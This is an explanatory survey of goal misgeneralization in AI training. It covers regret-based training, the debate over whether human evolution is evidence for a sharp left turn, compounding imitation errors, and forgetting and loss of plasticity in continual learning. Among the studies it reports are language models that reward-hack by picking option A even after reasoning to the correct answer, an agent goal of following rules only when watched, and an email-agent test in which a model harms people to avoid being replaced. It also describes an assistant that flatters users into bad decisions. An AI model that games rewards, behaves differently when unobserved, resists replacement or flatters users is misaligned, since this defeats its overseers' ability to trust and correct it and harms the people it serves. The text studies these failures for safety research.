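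regret = (highest V that any policy could earn) − (V of the present policy)

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible result for the true goal. In a **proxy-distinguishing distribution shift**, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in later conditions. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

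Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mixture of levels, and in practice stops at a policy whose average reward is within a small ε of the best. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the share of distinguishing levels, α, is 0.001. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.001 on average, which is within ε. If 90% of later levels are distinguishing with C = 0.5, the same policy can lose more than 0.45. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy exists whenever α is no greater than ε. They leave inductive bias out of the theorem, so it doesn't establish how likely training is to find that policy.

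Minimax-regret training aims to find the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary chooses the levels that maximize that regret. In the simplest case, the policy can see which level it is in, so some ideal policy has no regret on any level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this ideal has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one it encounters after training. Pursuing the proxy can therefore lower its average return by at most ε.

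In practice a program plays the adversary, and repeats these steps throughout training:

1. It draws new levels from the ordinary generator and estimates the agent's regret on each.
2. It keeps the levels with the highest estimates in a store of fixed size.
3. It trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their estimates. Once the agent does well on a level, the regret falls and another level takes its place.
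4. In a more advanced version called ACCEL, it also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the results if the regret on them is high.

The delivery robot might encounter a green locker and a yellow skip on one simulated street in 10,000. There it goes to the skip and earns 0 when it could have earned 1, a regret of 1. Its regret on ordinary streets is almost zero, so the program stores the unusual street and keeps reusing it until the robot goes to the locker.

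Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 10% down to 0.001%. In one game, the cheese was usually in the corner, and ordinary training on random levels produced mice that went to the corner unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with less. Ordinary training also needed about 10% in a version of the keys-and-chests game, but only 1% in a game with cheese on a dish. ACCEL was robust in all three games at every share above zero, provided it could use the exact highest reward for each level.

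The highest possible reward on a level is usually impossible to calculate outside simple mazes, so the agent's best past result on that level can be used instead. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. Chests were so rare in the distinguishing levels that the agent seldom did well by chance. Its best result stayed low, which kept the estimated regret low, so ACCEL passed over the levels most needed for training.

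The method also fails if neither the generator nor the random changes produce a distinguishing level. It relies on the reward being correct in strange levels, which developers are least likely to have checked. If the reward is wrong on some of these levels, a search for high regret could select them and train the agent on the error, which would be another instance of Goodhart's law.

### Goals that behaviour in training cannot separate

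All these remedies need at least one training case on which the two goals lead to different behaviour. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider what happens without one. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same best policies in all the conditions available for training. The goals diverge substantially if, under some other conditions, every policy that is best for one is very poor for the other.

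If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. This result assumes that training may return any agent that performs optimally in all the training conditions. An agent with the wrong goal can meet this requirement because the same policies are optimal for both goals in those conditions.

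The conclusion depends mostly on this assumption, and real training is not indifferent in this way. Brown and Young's agents had regular preferences that followed from their training. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes a related point against the claim that AIs will probably scheme because so many possible goals would lead them to. A similar count would imply that neural networks overfit massively, since many more parameter settings fit the training data and fail on new cases than succeed on both. But networks rarely overfit that badly. So the result of Friedl and colleagues rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but doesn't show how often systems learn the wrong goal. Inductive bias also doesn't always favour the right goal, as the coin experiment showed.

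Friedl and colleagues apply the result to honesty. Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether code is correct, using only examples that they can check without error. The model may learn to report what it believes about the code, or to predict what the engineers would conclude. Both give the same answers until the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineers to find. If the engineers instead make mistakes in training that follow a pattern the model can learn, then under some further assumptions every fully capable model will predict the engineers' verdict. The analysis assumes that the model and the engineers use the same variables to describe the world. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future methods could use information from inside the model to give feedback on honesty.

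More varied data would often distinguish between goals that produce the same behavior in training, but *Norms at a Price* (2026) describes a pair for which developers can't get the data they need. One goal is to follow the rules, and the other is to follow them only when someone can observe the agent. To train out the second goal, developers would need to observe what the agent does when nobody can observe it. Hidden observation would help only if the agent couldn't detect it. The difficulty also grows with autonomy, since autonomous agents work for long periods without anyone checking each action.

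### Experiments on language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) adapted the coin experiment for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and put the right answer at option A in all 1,266 training questions. Every reward was correct, but a model earned the same reward whether it solved the problem or just chose A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled.

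Llama 3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, chose A 94% of the time and answered 31% of the questions correctly. A copy trained on shuffled answers scored 82%. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time. Larger Qwen models, including one with 7 billion parameters, mostly kept solving the problems, so size alone does not explain which models took the shortcut of choosing A.

Some models worked out the right answer but then chose A. In its written reasoning, one model correctly calculated a difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, but its final answer was A. How often this happened is uncertain. For Qwen2.5-3B, an automatic check of the numbers put it at 19% of questions, while another language model acting as judge put it at 66%.

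The habit also spread to other subjects. Mishra and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B. After 200 further training steps on shuffled mathematics questions, it still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A. The test used a single prompt, and swapping the options showed that the model's choice depended on their position rather than on a preference for violence.

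The experiment shows that a model can keep reasoning skillfully while its choices follow something else. It is weaker evidence of a wrong goal, because always choosing A takes no skill. Under the test Langosco and colleagues proposed, a model following such a simple rule might well count as a device rather than an agent.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case of ambiguity between values in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained one copy of a Llama model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Both copies then had identical training on examples of the cheese preferences. These examples fit either value, and the earlier training determined how each copy generalised from them. The first copy came to prefer cheaper items in areas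 such as art and transport, and the second became more favourable to pro-American political positions.

Li and colleagues also used such documents to prepare models for a test in which a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. After a combination of the documents and ordinary training on examples of good behaviour, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another, and neither method was nearly as effective alone.

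It is unclear how well this method would work in leading systems. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of a different set of documents tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AI behaviour. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) found that, as a side effect, training on documents can link two behaviours of the same character, so that later training on one also brings out the other, even if that one is harmful.

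### Whether these systems have goals

Some critics doubt that a trained system has a goal apart from what it does. According to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, behaviour probably comes first and the goal is an observer's description of it. If so, "the skill carried over and the goal did not" may mean only that the agent competently did something nobody wanted. The CoinRun agent lends some support to this view, since its two components had learned different proxies and neither is clearly the agent's goal.

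A system's behaviour also leaves its goal ambiguous. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. The robot at the skip may be seeking something yellow, or it may be seeking a locker and mistake the skip for one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that observers can reasonably guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, but have no such starting point for a language model.

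One reply is that the definition doesn't require an inner goal. Langosco and colleagues ask only whether an agent appears to optimise something. Brown and Young's scores were useful because they predicted choices outside the data used to fit them, which a list of separate habits would not have done. This reply works for systems that behave consistently in new conditions, but it leaves open whether a given language model is one of them.

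Another reply is to measure goals and skills separately. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) first estimates what a model can do from its performance on parts of a task, then measures how fully it uses those abilities on the whole task. In this sense, a model that can take careful measurements but doesn't do so during the whole task lacks motivation rather than skill.

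Researchers can also look inside the system with probes, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes could recover an agent's position, the location of its goal and several of its planned moves. A similar probe might show whether the robot represents the skip as a locker. However, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that probes depend on the researcher's assumptions about what internal states mean, and that both probes and behavioural tests assume the possible goals can be listed in advance.

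The company may be able to repair its robot without settling this dispute. Training on streets with green lockers and yellow skips would help whether the robot seeks yellow things or misidentifies lockers. The distinction matters more where the company can't get the right training cases, because the two explanations then predict different behaviour. If someone labelled the skip, a robot that had mistaken it for a locker might correct itself, but a robot that seeks yellow things would have no reason to.

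## Human evolution as evidence about AI goals: the argument and its critics

The agents that ran past the coin or hoarded keys were small networks in simple games. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that the same failure has already happened in humans, who are generally intelligent. Their usual example is contraception. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but people who know this still use condoms.

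Yudkowsky makes the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* and Soares in *A central AI alignment problem* (both 2022). It has five premises:

1. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness, which counts the gene copies an organism passes on through its own offspring and through relatives it helps.
2. The humans it produced want other things, such as good food and sex, and hardly any of them try to maximise their fitness.
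3. In the environment where these wants evolved, pursuing them served fitness.
4. Once people had contraception and other new technology, the wants and fitness came apart.
5. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the respects that matter here.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI trained towards some goal will probably end up with a different one, and that the difference will matter most once the AI can reshape its surroundings. Soares calls this point the **sharp left turn**, when a system's skills begin to work far outside its training environment but its good behaviour fails to carry over.

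They also explain why skills should carry over better than goals. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which training corrects, but nothing corrects a wrong goal that fits every training case. Soares adds that a system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, and that these lessons are useful for almost any goal. This explanation doesn't depend on evolution, which they use as evidence that skills carry over better than goals in practice.

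Human evolution could support either a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that drives persist while their effects change, possibly by a lot. The strong claim is that capable minds end up with goals that bear little relation to anything their training favoured. Someone who accepts only the weak claim has a reason to worry about AI training but no estimate of how badly it will go.

### Whether selection had a target

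In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, Kaj Sotala disputes the first premise. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and has 100 moths, with the pale variant making up 60% of their colour genes. The breeder lets all the pale moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones breed, and each of them contributes 100 gene copies to the next generation. The pale variant's share rises to 67.5%. Each original pale copy leaves 45 copies on average, against 32.5 for each dark one. These averages are the variants' fitness. The breeder was aiming for pale moths, not fitness, and the averages measure how strongly the breeding favoured those moths.

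Natural selection can favour a trait and later favour its opposite. Dark moths did better in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale ones did better again when the air cleared. Some bacteria make a toxin together with an antidote, which helps them while their rivals have no protection. Once all the survivors carry the antidote, making the toxin is wasteful, and once none of them make the toxin, the antidote is wasteful too. When the antidote is lost, the population is vulnerable to the toxin again. Sotala infers that evolution never selected humans for a single target, but favoured a mixture of wants at different times. Developers, by contrast, can train an AI on one unchanging criterion, so the AI may turn out more reliable than humans.

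A reader's reply to the essay points out that selecting for anything also selects for whatever coincides with it in the cases at hand. Evolution could select for fitness only by favouring particular traits, such as pale colouring in moths in one place and dark colouring in another. Training an AI on human values would likewise favour the simplest thing that matches those values on the training data. This seems right, since the robot rewarded for reaching lockers could learn to seek yellow things even though the company never changed its criterion.

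Sotala's objection does not refute the weak claim, because we can restate the first premise without a target, by saying that selection favoured drives that led to more descendants. The objection is a bigger problem for the strong claim. If evolution favoured only particular wants, the strong claim depends on whether people have abandoned those wants.

### Whether people have abandoned their evolved wants

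Sotala thinks that for the most part they haven't. Sexual desire alone was never enough to produce surviving children, so people also evolved a wish to have children and to look after them, and most people still have both. People in earlier societies limited their families by infanticide and neglect, long before the pill. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset. Modern couples who weigh the burden and have one child may be using the same evolved judgement in new circumstances.

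Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in *A lot of people want kids*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if men cared about fitness itself, they would compete to donate sperm, but sperm banks pay their donors. They add that most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. They also imagine a safe treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and makes the child immune to illness. They expect most parents would eventually welcome it, which would show that parents want healthy children and families and don't care about their genes.

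The thought experiment is less decisive than the sperm bank example. Selection favours heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them, which is why animals gain nothing from extra copies of their DNA in each cell. The thought experiment works if the new machinery didn't pass the parents' traits on to grandchildren, but if it did, the parents would have given up very little of what selection favoured.

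Some human drives, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, are also too abstract to prescribe any particular behaviour, so they can lead to sudden changes in what people do. For nearly all of history nobody could eradicate a disease, and then people eradicated smallpox without needing any new drive. Sotala accepts this, but thinks our ancestors would have understood the motive and might have cheered. He expects we would mostly be happy with the result if an AI carried its drives into new situations in the same way.

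That depends on who corresponds to the AI's developers in the analogy. The ancestors shared the drives, so they would enjoy new ways of satisfying them. Developers are more like someone who cared only about an effect that the drives used to have. Suppose a company trains an assistant to please its users because pleased users are usually better off. The assistant's drive to please may stay recognisable even as it flatters people into bad decisions. This is all the weak claim requires. But human values have changed in ways that people from other times can mostly understand, which is evidence against the strong claim.

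### How to count success, and when

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell disputes the fourth premise. He argues that all that matters is the number of copies of a species' genes, and humans have more than 10,000 times as many as a typical species of great ape. And if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by species that died out this way, but nobody has found any.

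Critics in the discussion below the essay reply that selection raises a gene's share of the population, not its total number of copies, and the two can conflict. Suppose people without a certain gene average 2.2 surviving children while the gene is rare, and carriers always have 2% more than non-carriers. As the gene spreads to the whole population, it lowers everyone's number of children by a fifth. The gene still takes over because carriers have more children than non-carriers at every stage, but by then the average is 1.8 children and the population is shrinking. Measured by share, people today do badly, because most could have far more descendants than they choose to.

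Cannell answers that populations ruined by such genes die out, so selection also acts between groups. His critics think this is far weaker than selection within a group. They also object to picking a striking outcome and deciding afterwards that it was the goal of the search, since any search would then count as a success. Finally, Cannell argues that by any reasonable measure humans are not a failure. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the human case resembles a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that humans want what increases their fitness, because populations can grow for other reasons, such as better farming and medicine.

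Another objection is that people who wanted children more might have produced a smaller population. Raising a tenth child leaves less time for maintaining a community or learning how the world works, and these pursuits eventually led to industry and a population of billions. This may be true but would be very hard to test. However, a future population boom can't explain why these pursuits evolved, so they must have helped people reproduce at the time or been linked to something that did.

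Much of this dispute is about which period to judge by. Cannell uses the period from the origin of the human species to the present. Yudkowsky and Soares look ahead to a time when technology gives people many more ways to satisfy their wants without passing on their genes, and they cite falling birth rates as a sign of movement in that direction. Some of Cannell's supporters look even further ahead and expect groups with more children to replace those with fewer. They put the world fertility rate at 2.3 children per woman, just above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable.

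A rough calculation shows how much the date can matter. Suppose 5% of people belong to groups that average 3 surviving children per woman, the rest average 1.5, and children follow their parents' habits. The total population falls for four generations, to about 55% of its starting size. By the eighth generation it is 38% above where it started, and more than 90% of people come from the groups with large families. An observer judging by population size would report success today, a steep decline in a hundred years and success again in two hundred.

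The assumption that children follow their parents' habits is doubtful, because birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer, and no community seems entirely immune. Low birth rates therefore show that evolved desires can quickly stop promoting fitness, which is the weak claim, but they don't yet show what happens in the long run. Even if selection does restore large families, that should not reassure AI developers much. Selection can act over many generations to correct the fault, but Yudkowsky fears that a sufficiently powerful AI would leave no chance to correct anything.

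### Slow selection and fast learning

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the fifth premise. Learning is much faster than selection. A brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one small change to the gene pool. In most species, what an animal learns dies with it. Human culture overcame this by letting each generation learn from the last. Pope estimates that even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn outlives them, culture gathers information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

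On this account, human abilities rose sharply because an enormous amount of learning that had been going to waste began to accumulate. AI companies put most of their computing power into one large training run rather than training billions of short-lived learners and discarding what each one knows, so there is no similar waste for a system to recover. Pope argues that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to build a learner inside the training process, give it billions of times as much computation as the outer process, leave human values out of its objective and let it run unsupervised.

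Pope also denies that humans are an example of training in one environment and use in another, since a person born today learns from today's world, not the savannah. In his view, ancient and modern people are more like two copies of one network trained on different data, so it would be no surprise if they behaved differently.

This is a strong objection to treating the speed of human progress as a forecast for AI. The weak claim can still hold if we change the comparison. Suppose an engineer, instead of evolution, designed humans 100,000 years ago to leave many descendants. She gives them the ability to learn and some innate rewards, such as pleasure in sweet food and an aversion to injury. She tests the design on the savannah, adjusts it and leaves. Learning during a lifetime now corresponds to AI training, as Pope would prefer, and adults correspond to finished systems. The engineer would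 probably still fail to foresee soft drinks, video games that satisfy an urge to explore, or drugs that people take to suppress the hunger she gave them.

In this version, the problem is leaving capable learners alone with new technology. An engineer who stayed could have changed the rewards when soft drinks appeared. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (January 2025), a review of the dispute, likewise finds grounds for both reassurance and concern in an improved version of the analogy. It attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how autonomous AIs will be and how closely people will supervise them.

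Pope doesn't rule out very fast progress, since AIs could speed up AI research or collect the training data they need for a new skill. But he thinks developers could study both processes as they happened, and he expects most alignment methods to keep working. For example, he sees no reason why methods for training on human feedback should fail when developers find a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Such successes would not reassure Soares, who expects systems to do better and better on tests of good behaviour until the sharp left turn. He admits that people who are sceptical now may therefore stay sceptical until it is too late. This makes his position hard to test, so he relies heavily on the example of human evolution.

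### Room for the right concept

Gradient descent can also instil far more patterns in a mind than natural selection can, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves accept in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. This matters for the second premise. Soares explains that apes couldn't reason about fitness, so selection could only work through drives such as hunger. *AGI Ruin* concludes more broadly that even training on an exact and simple criterion doesn't put that criterion into the resulting mind.

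As the essay *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out, a language model, by contrast, can already define inclusive fitness very well, and it has detailed concepts of human welfare. Developers can therefore try to connect its motivation to a concept it already has. The essay concedes that having a concept of human welfare is not the same as caring about it. Biologists, for example, understand fitness but don't devote their lives to maximizing it. However, people acquired the concept of fitness long after their drives had formed, whereas a language model typically learns about human welfare from text before its developers train it to behave as an assistant. This difference in order weakens the inference from humans to AIs, although it doesn't guarantee that training will pick out the right concept.

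Training can give a model more detailed information than natural selection could ever have encoded in a genome, but that information can include errors. Yudkowsky points out that a model can learn the systematic mistakes of its human raters.

### Animal breeding as a rival comparison

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution in their book to warn people who expect that constantly selecting friendly AIs will produce friendly AIs. But nobody selected humans for friendliness. Dog breeders do select for it, and they choose the conditions in which they test the dogs, much as developers choose training data and rewards.

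*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes the results of dog breeding as fairly encouraging. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were deliberately bred for aggression. The essay argues that gradient descent should do better still, because breeders must wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter in response to every example.

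A similar programme that bred humans for friendliness and obedience over many generations would quite likely produce people who were friendly and obedient across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the most capable of these friendly people kept running the programme carefully, it might keep working until their descendants were far beyond present human ability, but then it could fail. The essay on breeding raises the same worry about dogs. A superintelligent dog might love its owner and still prefer to build a better one, who never tires of throwing sticks, and the existing humans could fare badly in the process.

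Defenders of the original argument reply that breeding controls only the traits the breeder checks. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can hardly tell orange from green, so selection for camouflage left the colour free to vary. Breeders selected pugs and bulldogs for their faces, and many of these dogs struggle to breathe. Dog breeders start with a familiar kind of animal, whereas a new AI could vary in ways that nobody has thought to test.

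That reply needs a qualification, because a network's inductive bias influences what training doesn't check, so the result isn't left entirely to chance. Developers can also supply billions of examples, while a breeder has only a few litters. But the bias may not favour the goal the developers intended, and breeders have the advantage that they can watch an adult dog among children before they breed from it. *AGI Ruin* points out that developers can't safely let an AI try to overpower people and then train it not to, so they must rely on behaviour learned in safe conditions carrying over to dangerous ones.

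The breeding comparison therefore counts mainly against the strong claim. It suggests that deliberate selection for a trait can work well over a wide range, but it is little evidence of how a bred trait behaves far outside that range, because no breeder has produced an animal much more intelligent than the breeder.

### What one case can show

Humans are a counterexample to the claim that optimising hard for some result must produce a mind that wants that result, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. No other animal pursues fitness as such either. Only the fourth premise, that general intelligence makes what a creature wants diverge from what increases its fitness, rests on one species.

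One case is much weaker evidence of how often something happens than of whether it can happen. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that processes that produce general intelligence give it mismatched goals 90% of the time or 30% of the time. Observing one mismatch triples the odds in favour of the 90% hypothesis, which raises its probability from 50% to 75%. If there is an even chance that evolution is too different from AI training to count at all, the probability rises only to 62.5%. That is a reason for concern, but far from the near-certainty that Yudkowsky expresses in *AGI Ruin*, where he also relies on many other arguments.

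The calculation also treats "mismatched" as a yes-or-no matter. Humans have become vastly more numerous, and most of them still want children, but they have far fewer than they could. People who agree on all these facts disagree about whether to call the result a mismatch, so we can't use the human case to estimate how large a mismatch to expect in an AI.

More direct evidence is now available for many questions. In the coin experiment, researchers could watch a network learn the wrong goal and then try out a remedy. Developers can test how a present-day language model behaves in a new setting without consulting human evolution. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and objects that such experiments are not observed cases of an optimiser producing a general intelligence, and that sceptics give them great weight while neglecting human evolution, the one case that is. His objection has some force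 for systems much more capable than any that researchers have tested, where the worry is that generality itself will cause patterns seen in earlier systems to fail. But Pope's and Sotala's criticisms also matter most for those systems, because we have only the resemblance between evolution and training to go on.

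## How failures accumulate over long deployments

A system can also fail without any sudden jump in ability. A small risk that recurs every year will probably cause the system to fail eventually unless something keeps reducing the risk.

### The arithmetic of repeated risk

Suppose the delivery company plans to run its robots forever, and each year there is a 1% chance of a fatal mismatch, a change in conditions that the robots handle so badly that the service has to close. The chance of the service surviving 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of it surviving 1,000 years is about 0.004%. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves each year, the service has about a 98% chance of surviving indefinitely.

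Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the risks in each year, given that the service has survived until then. The chance of surviving T years is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_T)

Suppose a service that has survived to year t has a risk r_t of failing during that year, and every yearly risk is below 1. Its chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the risks have a finite sum. The chance of surviving T years is the product (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r_T). Since 1 − r is never greater than e^(−r), this product is at most e^(−(r₁ + … + r_T)), which falls to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks after some year add up to less than ½. The service has a nonzero chance of surviving through that year, and from then on its chance of ever failing is below ½.

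A service can be certain to fail eventually even if its risk of failure falls every year. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on. The sum of these risks is infinite, so the service is certain to fail eventually, but the sum grows so slowly that the chance of surviving 1,000 years is still 93%. For a company that plans for decades, the total risk over those decades matters more than whether the sum would stay finite forever.

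A rising risk of failure is more worrying than a constant one. At a constant 0.1% a year, a service has a 97% chance of lasting 30 years. If the risk starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each year, the chance falls to 63%. Keeping several different models in service, a form of bet-hedging, makes it less likely that one mismatch stops them all, but it doesn't help if the risk rises for every model.

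Nobody knows the yearly risk in advance, so a long record of survival is useful evidence about it. Suppose the risk is either zero every year or 2% every year, with equal probability. The service then has a 57% chance of lasting 100 years, and if it does, the probability that its risk was zero rises from 50% to 88%. This inference assumes that the risk stays constant, but it can rise during a deployment in at least three ways.

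### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Suppose the robot learns by imitating recordings of human couriers. The couriers rarely strayed onto the grass verge, so the recordings contain almost nothing about getting back to the pavement. A small steering error can put the robot on the verge, where it is more likely to make another.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that an imitator's errors can compound. Let ε be the imitator's error rate in the situations the expert meets, and T the number of steps in the task. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the imitator's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

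The expected number of bad steps can grow with the square of the task's length because one mistake can lead to errors in the steps that follow. In the worst case, the robot never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong. When Tε is small, it is roughly the chance that the robot makes a mistake during the task. On average, about half the steps remain when that happens, so the expected number of bad steps is about T²ε/2. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the average is about 48 bad steps per delivery, concentrated in the roughly one delivery in ten that goes wrong. If mistakes had no after-effects, the average would be 0.1. Doubling the task to 2,000 steps raises the worst-case average from 48 to about 187.

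This growth can't continue indefinitely, because a robot can't get more than T steps wrong. Once T exceeds 1/ε, which is 10,000 steps in this example, the bound is higher than the number of steps, so it gives no information. A low error rate on the couriers' recordings therefore guarantees nothing about a robot that runs for months without a reset.

The extra cost grows more slowly if the imitator can recover from its mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers an imitator with error rate ε in the situations its own actions lead to. If each mistake would add at most u to the cost when the expert took over immediately afterwards, the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, which grows linearly with T. With u = 5, the robot's extra cost over 1,000 steps is at most 0.5.

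Their training method, DAgger, aims for a low error rate in those situations. The robot first learns from the couriers' recordings. It then drives by itself while a courier labels each situation with the right action. The company adds these examples to the earlier data and retrains the robot. After enough rounds, the data include the grass verge and the way back from it. The method needs an expert who can label the new situations, and it can't make every mistake recoverable. If the robot drives into a canal, u may be as large as the whole remaining task.

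The results can be much worse when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do. An imitator almost never matches the expert's angle exactly, so counting actions as right or wrong is not much use. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some such problems the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even when the expert's demonstrations are arbitrarily long. For example, if an unstable vehicle magnifies each deviation by 10% per step, a deviation of one millimetre becomes almost 14 metres after 100 steps. Exponential growth is the worst case, but it can also occur in a vehicle that straightens itself after a disturbance, if the imitator's steering varies smoothly with its situation and involves no randomness. The imitator's own corrections can then magnify a deviation that would otherwise have died out.

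### Systems that change the people and markets they act on

The robot can also make its surroundings less familiar by changing them, as it did when its forecasts affected which customers were home to answer the door. In that example, each retraining removed nine-tenths of the remaining gap between the robot's forecast and the stable point. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a general condition for this. After each retraining, the gap is at most

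ε · β/γ

times its previous size. Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β limits how abruptly the slope of the error function can change, and γ is the least amount by which that function curves upwards. If the factor is ½, ten rounds reduce the gap to about a thousandth of its original size. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

A fleet of robots might forecast whether a bridge will be crowded. When the forecast is "crowded", all the robots go another way and the bridge is clear. The company retrains the forecasting model on that result, so the next forecast is "clear" and the robots all meet on the bridge. Perdomo and colleagues describe an abstract version in which retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A prediction of ½ would have the lowest error, but retraining never reaches it. Share price forecasts can similarly change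 the outcomes they predict, because they influence trading, which moves prices.

People may also deliberately change their behavior in response to a model. In a simulation based on real credit records, Perdomo and colleagues let loan applicants change some of their details, such as the number of credit lines they had open, to look like safer borrowers. The changes had no effect on who later defaulted. If a bank's model treats having few credit lines as a good sign, the model will therefore cause concept shift, because more applicants will have few credit lines and the number will predict default less well than it did.

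The theorem assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. That may be reasonable for a few rounds of retraining, but it is doubtful over ten years. Applicants share advice about how to get a loan, and some customers who have waited at home for a late robot will stop ordering. If the bank returned to its original model after five years, its applicants would differ from those it had at the start. When the data changes in this way, the stable point can move as fast as retraining approaches it.

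### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Continued training is the obvious response to change, but it can also damage a network. The network may lose old skills while learning new ones (**catastrophic forgetting**) or become worse at learning anything new (**loss of plasticity**).

If a company keeps training its robot only on winter streets, the robot may forget how to drive in summer. Language models have the same problem, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour as well as its accuracy. The paper reports that mixing in some of the original training data greatly reduces forgetting. Making smaller adjustments during training also helps, but it takes many more steps.

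The type of training also affects how much a model forgets. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. In Llama and Qwen models, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and did at least as well on the new task. They traced the advantage to training on the model's own outputs, which keeps the model closer to its existing behavior. *RL's Razor* (2025) reported a similar result from dozens of models trained with different settings. Across these models, the KL divergence between the old and new model predicted how much the new one forgot.

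Loss of plasticity is harder to notice, because a network can keep its present skills while it loses the ability to acquire others. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on a long sequence of equally difficult tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly in early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

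Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, changing the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. With a standard reinforcement-learning method, the robot walked well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every trial, and most of the network's units had become inactive.

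L2 regularisation, which keeps the parameters small, largely prevented the loss of plasticity. So did continual backpropagation, which maintains variety in the network by resetting a tiny share of little-used units to random values at each step. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, made the loss worse. A developer who chooses a training method for its results on this year's test set could therefore end up with a system that learns badly in later years.

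Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy so that the main model never learned any Vietnamese.

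The two smallest models became slower to learn Vietnamese immediately after the first cycle. The model with 83 million parameters began to get worse only after the seventh. The largest improved for longer because knowing other languages helped, but it too eventually declined. Larger models could train for longer before declining, but doubling a model's size would less than double that amount of training. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a loss of plasticity when the mixture of languages stayed the same.

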